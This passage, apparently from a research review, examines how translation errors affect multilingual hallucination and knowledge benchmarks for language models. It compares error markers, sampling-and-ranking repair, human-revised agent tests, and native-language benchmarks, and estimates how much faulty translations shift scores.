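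However, each list summarises a whole sentence, so one wrong word may hardly change it. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that one sentence translates the other. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, used an embedding model to find unrelated translations that resembled the source sentence, and trained their checker to recognise these as errors. For a benchmark, the dangerous errors are small changes with large consequences, such as a dropped "except" or "CE" turned into "BCE".

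COMET, the best-known family of quality estimation models, was trained on scores that people gave to past translations. Some versions need only the source text and its translation. The models give each translation a single score, which doesn't show what is wrong with it. Earlier COMET models were also poor at detecting changed numbers and names, which are often the answers in a factual test.

Guerreiro and colleagues built xCOMET to fix both problems. It also learned from annotations in the style of MQM, or Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which professional translators mark each error and label its type and severity. xCOMET labels every piece of a translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It then converts the marks into penalties of 1, 5 and 10 points, adds them up to a total e, and calculates

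score = (25 − e) / 25

with a minimum of 0. This score is one ingredient of its overall rating. In tests with planted errors in English translations, the two versions of xCOMET overlooked between 0% and 3% of changed numbers and between 4% and 10% of changed names.

Under this formula, an item can score high even when a translation error makes its question unanswerable. If an annotator marks the turkey error as major, the item loses 5 points and scores 0.80. Five slightly awkward phrases elsewhere in the passage would lower the score by the same amount but leave the question answerable. Neither the formula nor the training data accounts for which words hold the answer. *Recovered in Translation* adds that quality estimation models give inconsistent results on longer texts and cannot detect whether a question still fits its options.

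The newest approach uses a general language model to do the MQM annotator's work. The prompt contains the source, the translation and a list of error types, and the model returns the faulty words with a label and a severity for each error. Unlike COMET, the model can also take instructions about the benchmark, such as to treat any change in the answer options as serious. A person or another model can then use the list of errors to repair the translation.

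### How many errors the markers find

Thellmann and colleagues compared these markers with professional annotation. They had a professional translator or linguist mark the errors in 225 segments from EU20, 25 in each of nine languages. Each segment is a whole benchmark item, and 36 came from TruthfulQA. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, the larger version of xCOMET, then marked the same segments.

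The main measure is span F1, where a span is a marked stretch of text. A machine's span matches a human's if the overlap covers at least 80% of the shorter one, and each span can match only once. Precision is the share of the machine's spans that match a human span, and recall is the share of human spans that the machine matches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

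If a person marks six errors and a model marks three, two of which match the person's, the model's precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.44. A model can't get a high F1 by marking everything, because its precision would be low.

| Marker | Recall | Span F1 | F1 for whether a segment has any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
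| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.2 was clearly the best, but it matched fewer than half of the errors that the professionals marked. Part of the shortfall may be due to how much text it marked for each error. Its spans were typically twice as long as the human ones, so where a person marked two separate words, it may have marked one phrase containing both, and the second word then counted as a miss. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 scored only 0.48 on a measure that counts overlapping characters instead of matching spans.

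The scores in the last column are much higher, but they may not mean that the markers can help a developer choose which items to send to a reviewer. The professionals marked about six errors per segment, so most segments probably had at least one. If 80% did, a marker that flagged every segment would score 0.89, slightly more than xCOMET-XXL or Mistral-Large. The automatic markers also hardly agreed on which segments had errors. Their agreement was 0.04, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

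Each language had only one human annotator, so nobody knows how well two professionals would have agreed. GPT-5.2 would be close to human performance if a second annotator had reached a span F1 of 0.60 against the first, but far behind if the second had reached 0.90. Having one annotator per language also makes it hard to compare languages. GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 in Slovenian and 0.34 in French, which could reflect the languages, the 25 items chosen, or one annotator's habits.

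In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026), two people sorted translations into five kinds of meaning-changing error or marked them as faithful. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. An AI judge's agreement with each of them was 0.68 and 0.77. So a model can match people at naming the main fault in a translation, which is much easier than finding every error and its exact position.

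The markers can be too strict or too lenient. For *PISA-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images and text, native speakers reviewed 50 translated items in each of five languages and rated 76% to 88% of them free of errors. GEMBA-MQM, a prompt for marking MQM errors, had generally passed a smaller share, so it may have been too strict. In the South Asian suite, the marker was too lenient. It accepted 89.8% of the translations at the first attempt, but native speakers later rejected 26.9% of a random sample of accepted items.

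A correcting model can use a list of marked errors even if the list is incomplete. In the South Asian project, the model received the source, the faulty translation and the error list, and was told to change only the marked words. The number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. However, the same judging procedure produced both counts. Corrections based on its own error list will naturally score better under it, and it would probably miss the same errors it missed the first time. Only 48.5% of the corrected items reached the required score of 98 out of 100.

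### Repair by sampling and ranking

*Recovered in Translation* takes a different route and looks for faults by comparing several translations of the same item. Its method, T-RANK, works like this:

1. A language model translates the question and its options together, several times over, with settings or prompts that make the versions differ.
2. A judge model ranks all the versions by criteria such as accuracy and whether the item still tests the same thing.
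3. The ranking runs again with the versions in a different order, until each has appeared once in every position.
4. The version with the best overall ranking wins.
5. The judge sees all the versions once more and corrects the winner.

With N versions, this takes 2N + 1 model calls per item, or 11 calls for five versions. For MMLU's 14,042 test questions, that is about 154,000 calls per language.

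Comparing several translations of the same text makes some errors easier to see. If one uses "life cycle" and the others use "lifespan", the difference can prompt the judge to recheck the English, which it might not do with a single fluent translation. This doesn't help with an error that appears in every version, because there is no difference to notice.

The order of the versions changes because AI judges tend to favour certain positions. In the Ukrainian MMLU, the version shown second received an average rank of 2.06, while the one shown fifth received 3.93. Without any bias, both would average 3. Rotation doesn't remove the judge's preference, but it gives every version one turn in the favoured position.

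Universal Self-Improvement (USI), which has the model combine the versions into one, needs fewer calls, only N + 1. The developers used USI for most of the tests they released, including all the WinoGrande versions, and T-RANK for four of the MMLU translations. The published results are therefore stronger evidence for sampling several versions than for T-RANK in particular.

The developers ran four mid-sized models on their translations and on existing ones. Average scores rose on all four benchmarks:

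| Benchmark | Average change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +3.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | +2.35 |
| HellaSwag | +1.63 |
| MMLU | +0.94 |

Most of the existing translations were automatic, but for Bulgarian the developers also had an older version made with the help of professional translators. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on the older version of WinoGrande, and three of the four scored higher on the older version of MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, scores were higher with the new automatic versions. The averages in the table include these Bulgarian comparisons. Without them, the gains calculated from the published results are about 4.2 points on WinoGrande and 1.3 on MMLU. The developers conclude that some languages and benchmarks still need human work.

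### Whether a higher score means a better translation

*Recovered in Translation* treats the higher scores as additional evidence of better translation. That is reasonable if most faults make items harder, but some make them easier. If a model did better on the faulty items than on the sound ones, repair lowers its score even though the test has improved.

Gender clues in a translated question could raise a model's score by giving away the answer. When the developers removed them from the Ukrainian WinoGrande, three models gained between 2.3 and 5.5 points, while Gemma 3 12B, which had done best on the old version, lost 3.9. Perhaps the strongest model had been using the clues, though nobody has tested this. If so, its lower score is the more accurate one. Higher scores therefore don't prove that a translation is better, since a translation that reveals the answer would also raise them.

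Models may also find machine-written wording easier, as the Basque TruthfulQA results hinted, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new versions. An AI judge's comparison of the new Ukrainian MMLU with Global-MMLU offers some independent support for the new translations, since it didn't use model scores. The judge preferred the new version for 62% of the questions and the old one for 14%. In Lithuanian, however, it preferred the old version for a quarter of the questions, so replacing a whole test can make some items worse. The most convincing evidence would come from bilingual reviewers comparing the two versions without knowing which was new, together with model scores on the items where they found a real difference.

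None of the four benchmarks measures hallucination. WinoGrande gained most, probably because its items depend on grammar and on the exact relation between two nouns. Short factual questions depend less on these, and sampling might help mainly with their ambiguous words and names.

### The repaired agent tests

The largest reported gains come from *GAIA-v2-LILT*. GAIA tests AI agents, which are models that can search the web, read files and use other tools. An earlier project machine-translated GAIA's 165 tasks into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Kim and colleagues ran their scripts on the translated tasks, then had separate AI judges assess fluency, accuracy, cultural fit and whether the answer still matched the question. One bilingual linguist reviewed each task with these results on screen, and a second linguist and a machine learning researcher checked the review.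 The share of tasks they changed ranged from 81% in German to 100% in Hindi.

Three leading models from early 2026 then attempted both versions. Every score was higher on the revised version, by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. The smallest gain was GPT-5.4's in Portuguese, from 47.3% to 58.2%, or 18 more tasks solved. The largest was Claude Opus 4.6's in Hindi, from 29.7% to 62.4%, or 54 more tasks. In English the models scored between 66.7% and 79.4%. Much of the models' apparent weakness in other languages disappeared once people had revised the test.

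In that revision, the reviewers repaired translations, but they also moved tasks to local settings and adjusted their difficulty. They moved one task, about a road trip with bottles to return for a deposit, from American highways to Korean ones and gave it a new date, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. The Korean task was then different from the English one, so a higher score can't show how much damage the original translation had done. All three authors work for LILT, which sells translation and human review and so benefits from their finding that human review is valuable. They have released the data and the code, so others can check the edits.

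Kim and colleagues' breakdown by type of fault is more useful for hallucination benchmarks than the overall gains. After the revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed, in either direction, in 67.9% of tasks where reviewers had flagged a mismatch between question and answer and 40.6% of tasks where they had flagged awkward language. Many tasks had several faults, and some results would have changed without any edits because agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The difference still suggests that a reviewer with limited time should check the reference answers before polishing the prose. GAIA's scorer accepts little beyond the stored answer. In one German chess task, the answer key still had the English notation Rd5, with R for rook, so a model that correctly wrote the German Td5, with T for *Turm*, got no credit.

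## The view that questions should be written in the target language

Correcting a translation doesn't change what the questions are about, so even a perfect Thai translation of TruthfulQA would include a question about why dollars are called "bucks". People who want new questions written in each language see this as the main fault of translated tests.

A benchmark score estimates how often a model goes wrong on questions like those in the test. Someone in Thailand is probably more likely to ask about Thai schools, laws or funerals than about American money, but an English-speaking author had little reason to write questions about those Thai subjects. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MSQA* of an "Illusion of Cultural Alignment", in which a model's fluent Thai leads people to assume that it knows about Thailand.

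Suppose a share w of a person's questions concern their own country. If the model's error rate is h on those and g on everything else, the error rate this person meets is

E = (1 − w)g + wh

A translated English test measures g at best. With w = 0.3, g = 0.10 and h = 0.60, E is 0.25, two and a half times the rate the translated test would give. Better translation improves the estimate of g but leaves h unknown. The argument depends on how far apart g and h are, because not knowing h would hardly matter if they were about equal.

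English sources seem to cover little of the local material. Chen and colleagues searched for English evidence for the 913 non-English questions in their benchmark and found direct evidence for only 43, or 4.7%, although they call the search conservative. Some English questions also translate poorly. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and dropped 45 of its 817 questions because the Arabic was unclear or had lost the intended meaning.

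### How developers build native tests

A native benchmark is one whose questions were written in the target language. A person or a language model may have written them, and they need not be about local subjects.

*Chinese SimpleQA* has 3,000 short factual questions. A language model wrote 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia and similar texts, and the developers threw out the 37% that four strong models all answered correctly. Fixed rules and a model with web search removed another 2,840. Two people then answered each remaining question independently, citing at least two web pages each, and a third person settled disagreements. The developers kept a question only if the human answer matched the model's. The rules exclude questions with two defensible answers, such as the year Zhu Qizhen became emperor, since he took the throne in 1435 and again in 1457. Only 323 questions are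 about Chinese culture. Many of the others, on subjects such as engineering and natural science, could as easily appear in an English test.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, separated local from global knowledge more deliberately. Their benchmark, KoLasSimpleQA, covers Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. They treated Wikipedia pages with no counterpart in another language as local and those with the most counterparts as global. GPT-4o extracted simple facts from the pages, such as that Milan is the capital of Lombardy, and turned them into questions. After an automatic filter, native speakers answered the questions without seeing the reference answers. A question was kept only if two of them agreed that its reference answer was right. This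 left 1,306 global questions and 841 local ones.

People wrote more of the Arabic benchmark. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 1,500 questions, most from native speakers and a few translated from TruthfulQA. They removed 347 that were ambiguous, poorly sourced or otherwise unsuitable, and ran 17 models on the rest. They kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated, and used what they had learned about which kinds of question cause hallucinations to write 500 more. People then labelled all of the models' 14,059 answers, so no AI judge's errors affect the results. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, uses the same questions.

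MSQA has 1,064 questions in 11 languages, all on local history, beliefs, customs, expressions or cultural products. Native speakers wrote them from sources such as regional forums, folklore sites and France's official legal database. Software checked each answer against web evidence and looked for ambiguity. Expert inspectors then reviewed the wording and the sources, and native speakers went through the remaining questions again.

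### How much worse models do on local questions

KoLasSimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA and MSQA all report an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If C is the share of correct answers and N the share of questions the model declined,

F = C / (1 − N/2)

A declined question therefore counts as half a question in the total. In the table, the broader and local sets for KoLasSimpleQA are its global and local parts. For Chinese SimpleQA, the broader set is the whole benchmark and the local set is its questions on Chinese culture.

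| Benchmark | Model | F-score, broader set | F-score, local set |
|---|---|---|---|
| KoLasSimpleQA | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 37.6 |
| KoLasSimpleQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 30.8 |
| KoLasSimpleQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 83.7 | 23.6 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | o1-preview | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 59.7 | 39.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Doubao-pro-32k | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The gaps between global and local questions in KoLasSimpleQA are very large, but they don't separate the effect of language from the effect of obscurity. The global questions come from the most widely covered pages on Wikipedia, and the local ones from pages that exist in only one language. One global question asks which continent the Nile flows through, while a local one asks which mountain range the Arik Ridge belongs to. A page about a minor ridge in Ohio would probably produce a hard question too, but Jiang and colleagues have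 no set of obscure English-only pages for comparison.

Comparing models on the same questions avoids much of this problem, since obscurity should hurt all of them. On Chinese SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-preview beats ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k by 2.6 points overall but trails it by 16.1 points on Chinese culture. In KoLasSimpleQA, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores 52.4 to GPT-4o's 24.0 on local Chinese questions, but 25.3 to GPT-4o's 38.4 on local Korean ones. On the global questions, the two are less than two points apart in both languages. Someone who tested only the global questions would have concluded that the two models serve Chinese and Korean speakers about equally well.

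HalluScore shows a similar pattern. Its developers label 308 of the 827 questions as culturally Arab. The published rates imply that GPT-5 made false claims about the world on 33% of these and 20% of the rest, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 235B did so on 77% and 49%. Trick questions are about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference. History might explain some of it, because 49% of the cultural questions are historical, compared with 17% of the others. Some models built for Arabic don't fit the pattern. Allam hallucinated on roughly 69% of the cultural questions and 68% of the rest. Jais did somewhat better on the cultural questions than on the rest, but still got three quarters of them wrong.

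Models score low on local questions mostly because they give wrong answers. Admitting that they don't know would also lower their scores, but it would be no cause for alarm in a hallucination test. On MSQA, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 43.2% of its attempts at the questions and declined only 1.7%. Chen and colleagues found that most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Jiang and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.13 on global questions and 0.50 on local ones.

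Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception. It declined 38.8% of the MSQA questions and ranked seventh of 21 models by F-score, but it had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 21.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest F-score, answered 29.6% of the questions wrong. For readers who care mainly about invented facts, the share of wrong answers is more useful than the F-score.

The models seem to lack knowledge more than they struggle with the language. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the questions into English first, most models improved on the global questions but generally did better on the local ones in the original language. In a similar experiment on MSQA, translation into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, and adding web search to the translated questions raised it only to 25.8. Training on local text may help. On the 84 French questions, a small model built for French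 got 11 right and a general model of the same size got 3, though the two models differ in other ways and the numbers are very small.

### Agreement with users' preferences

If native tests capture something that translated ones miss, they might also better predict which models people prefer. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* also included CMMLU, a native test made from Chinese exam questions, in its comparison with Chatbot Arena votes. Across 30 models, CMMLU's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the votes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for the human-translated Global-MMLU, so human translation made almost no difference.

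Cultural content is only one possible reason. Strong models tend to score well on everything, and users tend to vote for strong models. If a test and the votes have nothing in common except general ability, the correlation between them is roughly

r(test, votes) = r(test, ability) × r(votes, ability)

If the votes correlate with ability at 0.85, a test that correlates with ability at 0.80 will correlate with the votes at 0.68, and one that correlates with ability at 0.56 will correlate with the votes at 0.48. The inputs are invented, but the results closely match the real correlations without assuming any effect of Chinese culture. CMMLU may simply separate strong models from weak ones more cleanly, perhaps because it has fewer faulty items or a better spread of difficulty.

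Other results in the same study support this explanation. In Chinese, agreement with the votes was 0.82 for a translated version of the ARC science questions and 0.86 for the translated maths problems of MGSM. Both figures were higher than CMMLU's, although neither benchmark was written specifically for China. Translated TruthfulQA, the only hallucination benchmark in the comparison, reached 0.55, but there was no native truthfulness test to compare it with.

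Thirty models is also a small sample. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.13 to 0.72 for machine-translated MMLU. The overlap makes the difference look less certain than it is, because both figures come from the same models and votes. But the comparison covers only one native test in one language. Comparing only models of similar overall strength would show more clearly whether local knowledge affects the votes.

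### Removing local content instead

Developers can also remove American questions without replacing them with local ones. *VeritasQA* (Aula-Blasco, Falcão and colleagues, 2025) keeps or adapts 288 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and adds 65 new ones. All 353 are available in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician.

Their reasoning is partly about fairness. They expect any general-purpose model to know what the Earth's outer core is made of, but a model trained only on African languages will have seen little about Walmart. They therefore removed questions about English words and about particular countries' laws, politics and superstitions.

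They also wanted answers that would stay true. One accepted answer in TruthfulQA lists Russia as a member of the Council of Europe, which expelled it in March 2022. Other items were weak from the start. The evidence about a goldfish's memory came from a news story about a 15-year-old schoolboy and an episode of the television show *MythBusters*, and an accepted answer about Northern Ireland wrongly placed it in Great Britain. Correcting or deleting such items once, before translation, spares every later translator the same work. The set is also small enough, at about 20,000 words in English, for professionals to translate cheaply.

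For new questions, Aula-Blasco and colleagues drew partly on lists of misconceptions in the Arabic, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Spanish and Turkish editions of Wikipedia. This partly answers the complaint that English speakers choose all the questions, although 82% of the items still derive from TruthfulQA. Two outside researchers, one Japanese and one South African, tried 100 items. Both chose exactly the right answers on 48 of the first 50 and 47 of the second 50. They worked in English, so their results support the answer key but don't show whether the translations are accurate.

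Calvo Figueras and colleagues object that models find universal questions easier in every language, so questions that depend on place and time may be better for testing truthfulness. VeritasQA was hard enough to test the small models its developers ran. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B ranked the best answer first on only 37% of the questions. Scores above 90 on KoLasSimpleQA's global questions suggest that stronger models have less room to improve on widely known facts. But those questions were about the best-known subjects on Wikipedia, and developers could make universal questions harder by choosing less familiar science.

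Harder science questions still wouldn't show whether a model invents facts about Galicia. In terms of the earlier formula, VeritasQA gives a cleaner estimate of g but doesn't measure h.

### What native tests give up

Tests written in each language lack the parallel questions that make translated tests comparable across languages. On MSQA, 20 of the 21 models score lower in Japanese than in Thai, even though models have far more Japanese text to learn from. Chen and colleagues explain that the Thai questions are easier on average and that more of the Japanese ones concern deep history and belief systems. The scores therefore don't show that models know Thailand better than Japan.

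Supporters of native tests can reply that a developer choosing a model for Japanese users needs to compare models in Japanese, which MSQA allows. KoLasSimpleQA also has an English version of every question, so researchers can change the language while keeping the fact the same. MultiLoKo, a set of local questions in 31 languages, supports a more controlled comparison of native and translated questions.

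Difficulty is a problem even within one language, because developers often select questions that models get wrong. Chinese SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4-Plus got wrong. This puts those four at a disadvantage against models not used in the selection, including the two with the highest scores, o1-preview and Doubao-pro-32k. HalluScore reports results for the same 17 models that were used to select its questions. GPT-5's overall hallucination rate of 25% is therefore its rate on questions chosen or designed to cause hallucinations, and its rate on everyday Arabic questions is probably lower. Translated tests have the same problem, because TruthfulQA's and SimpleQA's developers also selected questions that models got wrong.

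Writing questions in each language is also expensive. After all its rounds of review, MSQA has only 80 to 95 questions in each language other than English and Chinese. With 82 questions in Malay, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Native tests are still common. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* found that 61.4% of the 2,024 papers it surveyed used untranslated material. But China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States account for at least 40% of the development work, and speakers of Galician or Basque have fewer people and less money for it.

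Language models can draft questions cheaply, but the resulting benchmark may favour the model that wrote it. GPT-4o wrote and filtered KoLasSimpleQA's questions and judged the answers, and it also leads the local part by almost 7 points. Nobody has tested whether its other roles raised its score. Chen and colleagues did check whether the judge favoured its own answers in MSQA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the judge and the top scorer. Human reviewers checked 600 of its decisions and agreed with 98% of them. The rate was also 98% for decisions on Gemini's own answers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain its 13-point lead.

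Human authors also make mistakes. Ingimundarson and colleagues found faulty items in tests written in Icelandic as well as in translated ones. Relevant facts can also differ between countries that share a language. Alansari and Luqman left law out of HalluScore because it varies so much between Arab countries that many questions would have had no single right answer. Their remaining examples still include questions that concern foreign countries for a user in Algeria, such as those about Qatar's rate of value-added tax, the first vice-president of the United Arab Emirates and the founding of the Egyptian football league.

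## How much translation errors change scores and rankings

Counting translation errors doesn't show how much they lower scores, because many are harmless. Most attempts to measure this effect use tests of knowledge, logic or maths, but errors spoil items in much the same ways in hallucination benchmarks.

### How an error becomes a wrong score

A translation error that changes a question can make a correct answer look wrong. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, describe an English maths problem that asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts. The German version left out the "not", so a model that correctly answers the German question gives the number of scouts, which doesn't match the stored answer, and gets no credit. In a hallucination benchmark, the scorer would record that correct reply as a false statement.

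Subtler changes have the same effect. In the French MMLU, an item asking for a moral judgment translates the option "Wrong" as "Faux", which means factually false, not morally wrong. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. Thellmann and colleagues list both among the items that a model solved in English but not in translation.

If a translation error changes the reference answer, a scorer can mark a correct response wrong. Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, describe a question about an English landscape painter whose answer is John Constable. Microsoft's Azure Translator translated his name as "Juan Alguacil" (*alguacil* is a Spanish word for a constable) but left the other three painters' names unchanged. GPT-4 then chose Joshua Reynolds. In a free-text test with the same reference answer, the answer key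 would make "John Constable" incorrect.

In detection tests, a translation error can make the label wrong. XNLI has an English pair labeled "contradiction" in which one sentence recalls "a pretty scary day" and the other says the day was relaxing. According to *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, the Urdu version recalls a beautiful day, which doesn't contradict a relaxing one. The label stayed the same, so a model that answered "neutral" was marked wrong.

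Translation can also remove a planted error. In another of the German maths problems, a man rounds his prices up, whereas in the English version he rounds them to the nearest dollar. If a detection test had used that English text as its source and planted "rounds up" in the summary, the source and summary would agree after translation into German, but the label would still be "hallucination".

### Detection tests that copy their labels from English

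Several multilingual detection sets take their labels from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 English claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *XFEVER*, used DeepL to translate claims and their evidence into five languages and kept the English labels (supported, refuted or not enough information). They explicitly assume that if a translator neither drops nor changes anything, evidence that refutes a claim in English must also refute it in Japanese. To check whether the method of translation mattered, they also had professionals translate 600 of the pairs.

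Their example shows how a label can stay correct by luck despite a translation error. The claim is that Roman Atwood is a content creator, and the English evidence is that he is best known for his vlogs. The Japanese and Chinese translations both have "blogs" instead. A blogger is also a content creator, so the label "supported" is still correct. If the claim had been that Atwood makes videos, the translated evidence would no longer have supported it.

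Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2025) built *Poly-FEVER* specifically for hallucination detection. They took 77,973 claims from FEVER and two scientific collections, kept only those labelled true or false, and ran them through Google Translate into ten languages for $2,644. They rejected DeepL because it garbled sentence structure, and avoided language models because they feared these would invent details. Co-authors read selected claims in two languages. A language model then rated the translations of 5% of the set, with averages from 88.9 out of 100 in Amharic to 93.0 in Korean. The paper describes no relabelling of the translated claims. An average near 90 doesn't show how many labels became wrong, since it could occur even if translation reversed the meaning of one claim in ten.

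Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, did the same with HaluEval and a trivia set, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate them into French, Bangla and Amharic. They checked 100 items per language from each set and judged 96% of the translations accurate, though they relied on back-translation for French and Amharic. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) gives the most cautious advice, recommending the 127,000 machine-translated claims in its Czech version of FEVER only for models that are less sensitive to noise. It paired the claims with Czech Wikipedia instead of translating the English evidence, so some of the noise probably comes from differences between the English and Czech Wikipedias.

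The direct way to find out how many labels still hold after translation is to have people relabel the translated items. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* did this for XNLI, with native speakers labelling 200 pairs at a time.

| Version of XNLI | Share of new labels that matched the English ones |
|---|---|
| English original | 90.5% |
| Hindi, human translation | 66.5% |
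| Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Urdu, human translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |

People disagree on one in ten English labels, so the English agreement rate is the right baseline. Even with Google's better translations, agreement was 10.5 points lower than that in Hindi and 19.5 points lower in Urdu.

These figures probably overstate the damage from translation. The model XLM-R, trained on English pairs, matched the original labels on 77.2% of the human-translated Hindi pairs and 74.0% of the Urdu ones, more often than the native speakers did. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, too small to explain the difference. Either the native speakers made a fair number of mistakes of their own, or the model used clues that remain in a bad translation, such as a negative word in the second sentence.

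The effect on a true-or-false test is easy to calculate. If translation reverses a share ε of the labels, and a detector would otherwise be right a share a of the time, its score is

A = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = a − ε(2a − 1)

If a tenth of the labels are reversed, a detector that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The drop is larger for more accurate detectors, and there is no drop for a detector that guesses at random.

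Developers can avoid copied labels by creating the test answers directly in each language. For mFAVA, a test in 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, had GPT-4 write the answers in each language and insert errors. Annotators then marked the hallucinations in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish without seeing where GPT-4 had put them. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used machine translation only for the training data for their hallucination detector. NLLB translated about 30,000 English examples, and software transferred the marks on the hallucinated words to the translations. Errors in that step make the detector worse but don't affect the test's labels, so the test can still be used to measure the detector's precision and recall. They use these measurements to correct their estimates of how often models hallucinate.

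The drawback is that this method depends on GPT-4. The best German detector had an F1 of 89.5 against GPT-4's labels but only 65.0 against human labels, probably because GPT-4 had also written the hallucinations in the training data. Abdaljalil and colleagues, who also insert errors after translating, had two native speakers label every edited text without seeing which type of error it should contain. The two speakers' chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English.

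### Earlier findings on XNLI and the Spanish MMLU

A translation without errors can still change scores. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, traced one such effect to XNLI's translators translating the two sentences of each pair separately. A word that appeared in both English sentences could therefore be translated as two different words. Models trained on English pairs had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. That sign was weaker in the translated pairs, and XLM-R chose "follows" for only 27.0% of them on average, although it was the correct answer for a third.

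Much of the apparent language gap came from training models on original text and testing them on translated text. Training XLM-R on a machine-translated Finnish version of the data raised its average XNLI score from 81.0% to 83.4%, even though Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages. The gain came from training on translated text, whatever the language. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much ability models lose outside English.

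They also found scores moving the other way. They had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish, then had the pairs translated into English, once by professionals and once by machine. XLM-R scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals, but 78.5% on the machine translation and 77.5% on the professional one.

This effect could also matter for faithfulness tests, which likewise pair a source text with a claim about it. It was weaker in question-answering datasets whose translators saw the passage and question together, so developers can largely avoid it by translating each item as a whole. Current chatbots may also rely less on words shared between the two texts than models trained for this one task on English examples.

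To study outright translation errors, Plaza and colleagues ran GPT-4 on three MMLU subjects in English and in two Spanish translations, one by Azure Translator and one by ChatGPT.

| Subject | Questions | Wrong in English | Wrong in Azure's Spanish | Wrong in ChatGPT's Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 47 | 65 | 66 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 43 | 66 | 57 |
| US foreign policy | 100 | 3 | 10 | 11 |

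Two experts then read every question that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. Azure's translation had 69 of these, and 59 contained a translation fault. After the experts fixed the faults, GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 right. Those 34 are 2.8% of all the questions, compared with a total gap of 4.0 points between English and Azure's Spanish. ChatGPT's translation had fewer faults, and GPT-4 got only about a quarter of its 57 such questions right after the fixes.

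Some translated questions could not be fixed. "American multiplication table" was once a phrase for the rapid growth of the US population, and Spanish has no equivalent. Both systems translated it literally, and GPT-4 answered the question incorrectly both times.

The 2.8 points are best read as an upper estimate. GPT-4's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so it might have answered a few of the 34 questions correctly on a second attempt without any repair to the translation. Plaza and colleagues also didn't check the questions that GPT-4 got wrong in English and right in Azure's Spanish, of which there were 21, by subtraction from their totals. If faulty translations made some of those easier, repairing them too would have lowered the Spanish score.

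### A regression on 4,993 answers

Thellmann and colleagues attempted a larger estimate without correcting any translations. They took 651 item-language pairs from EU20's DeepL translations of MMLU, the ARC science questions and the GSM8K maths problems. Eight open models, with 5.6 billion to 111 billion parameters, had answered these items in English and in translation. This gave 4,993 answers to translated items, 215 fewer than the expected 5,208. Exactly 215 of the pairs are maths problems, so one model's maths results appear to be missing.

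They then asked whether models did worse on translations that contained a marked error. Their main equation is a logistic regression:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(β_T T + β_S S + β_EN y_EN + C)

Here y is 1 if the model answered the translated item correctly. T is 1 if an automatic marker found at least one translation error, S is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a fault in the English original, and y_EN is 1 if the same model answered the English version correctly. C stands for separate adjustments for each language, benchmark and model. The function σ turns the sum into a probability.

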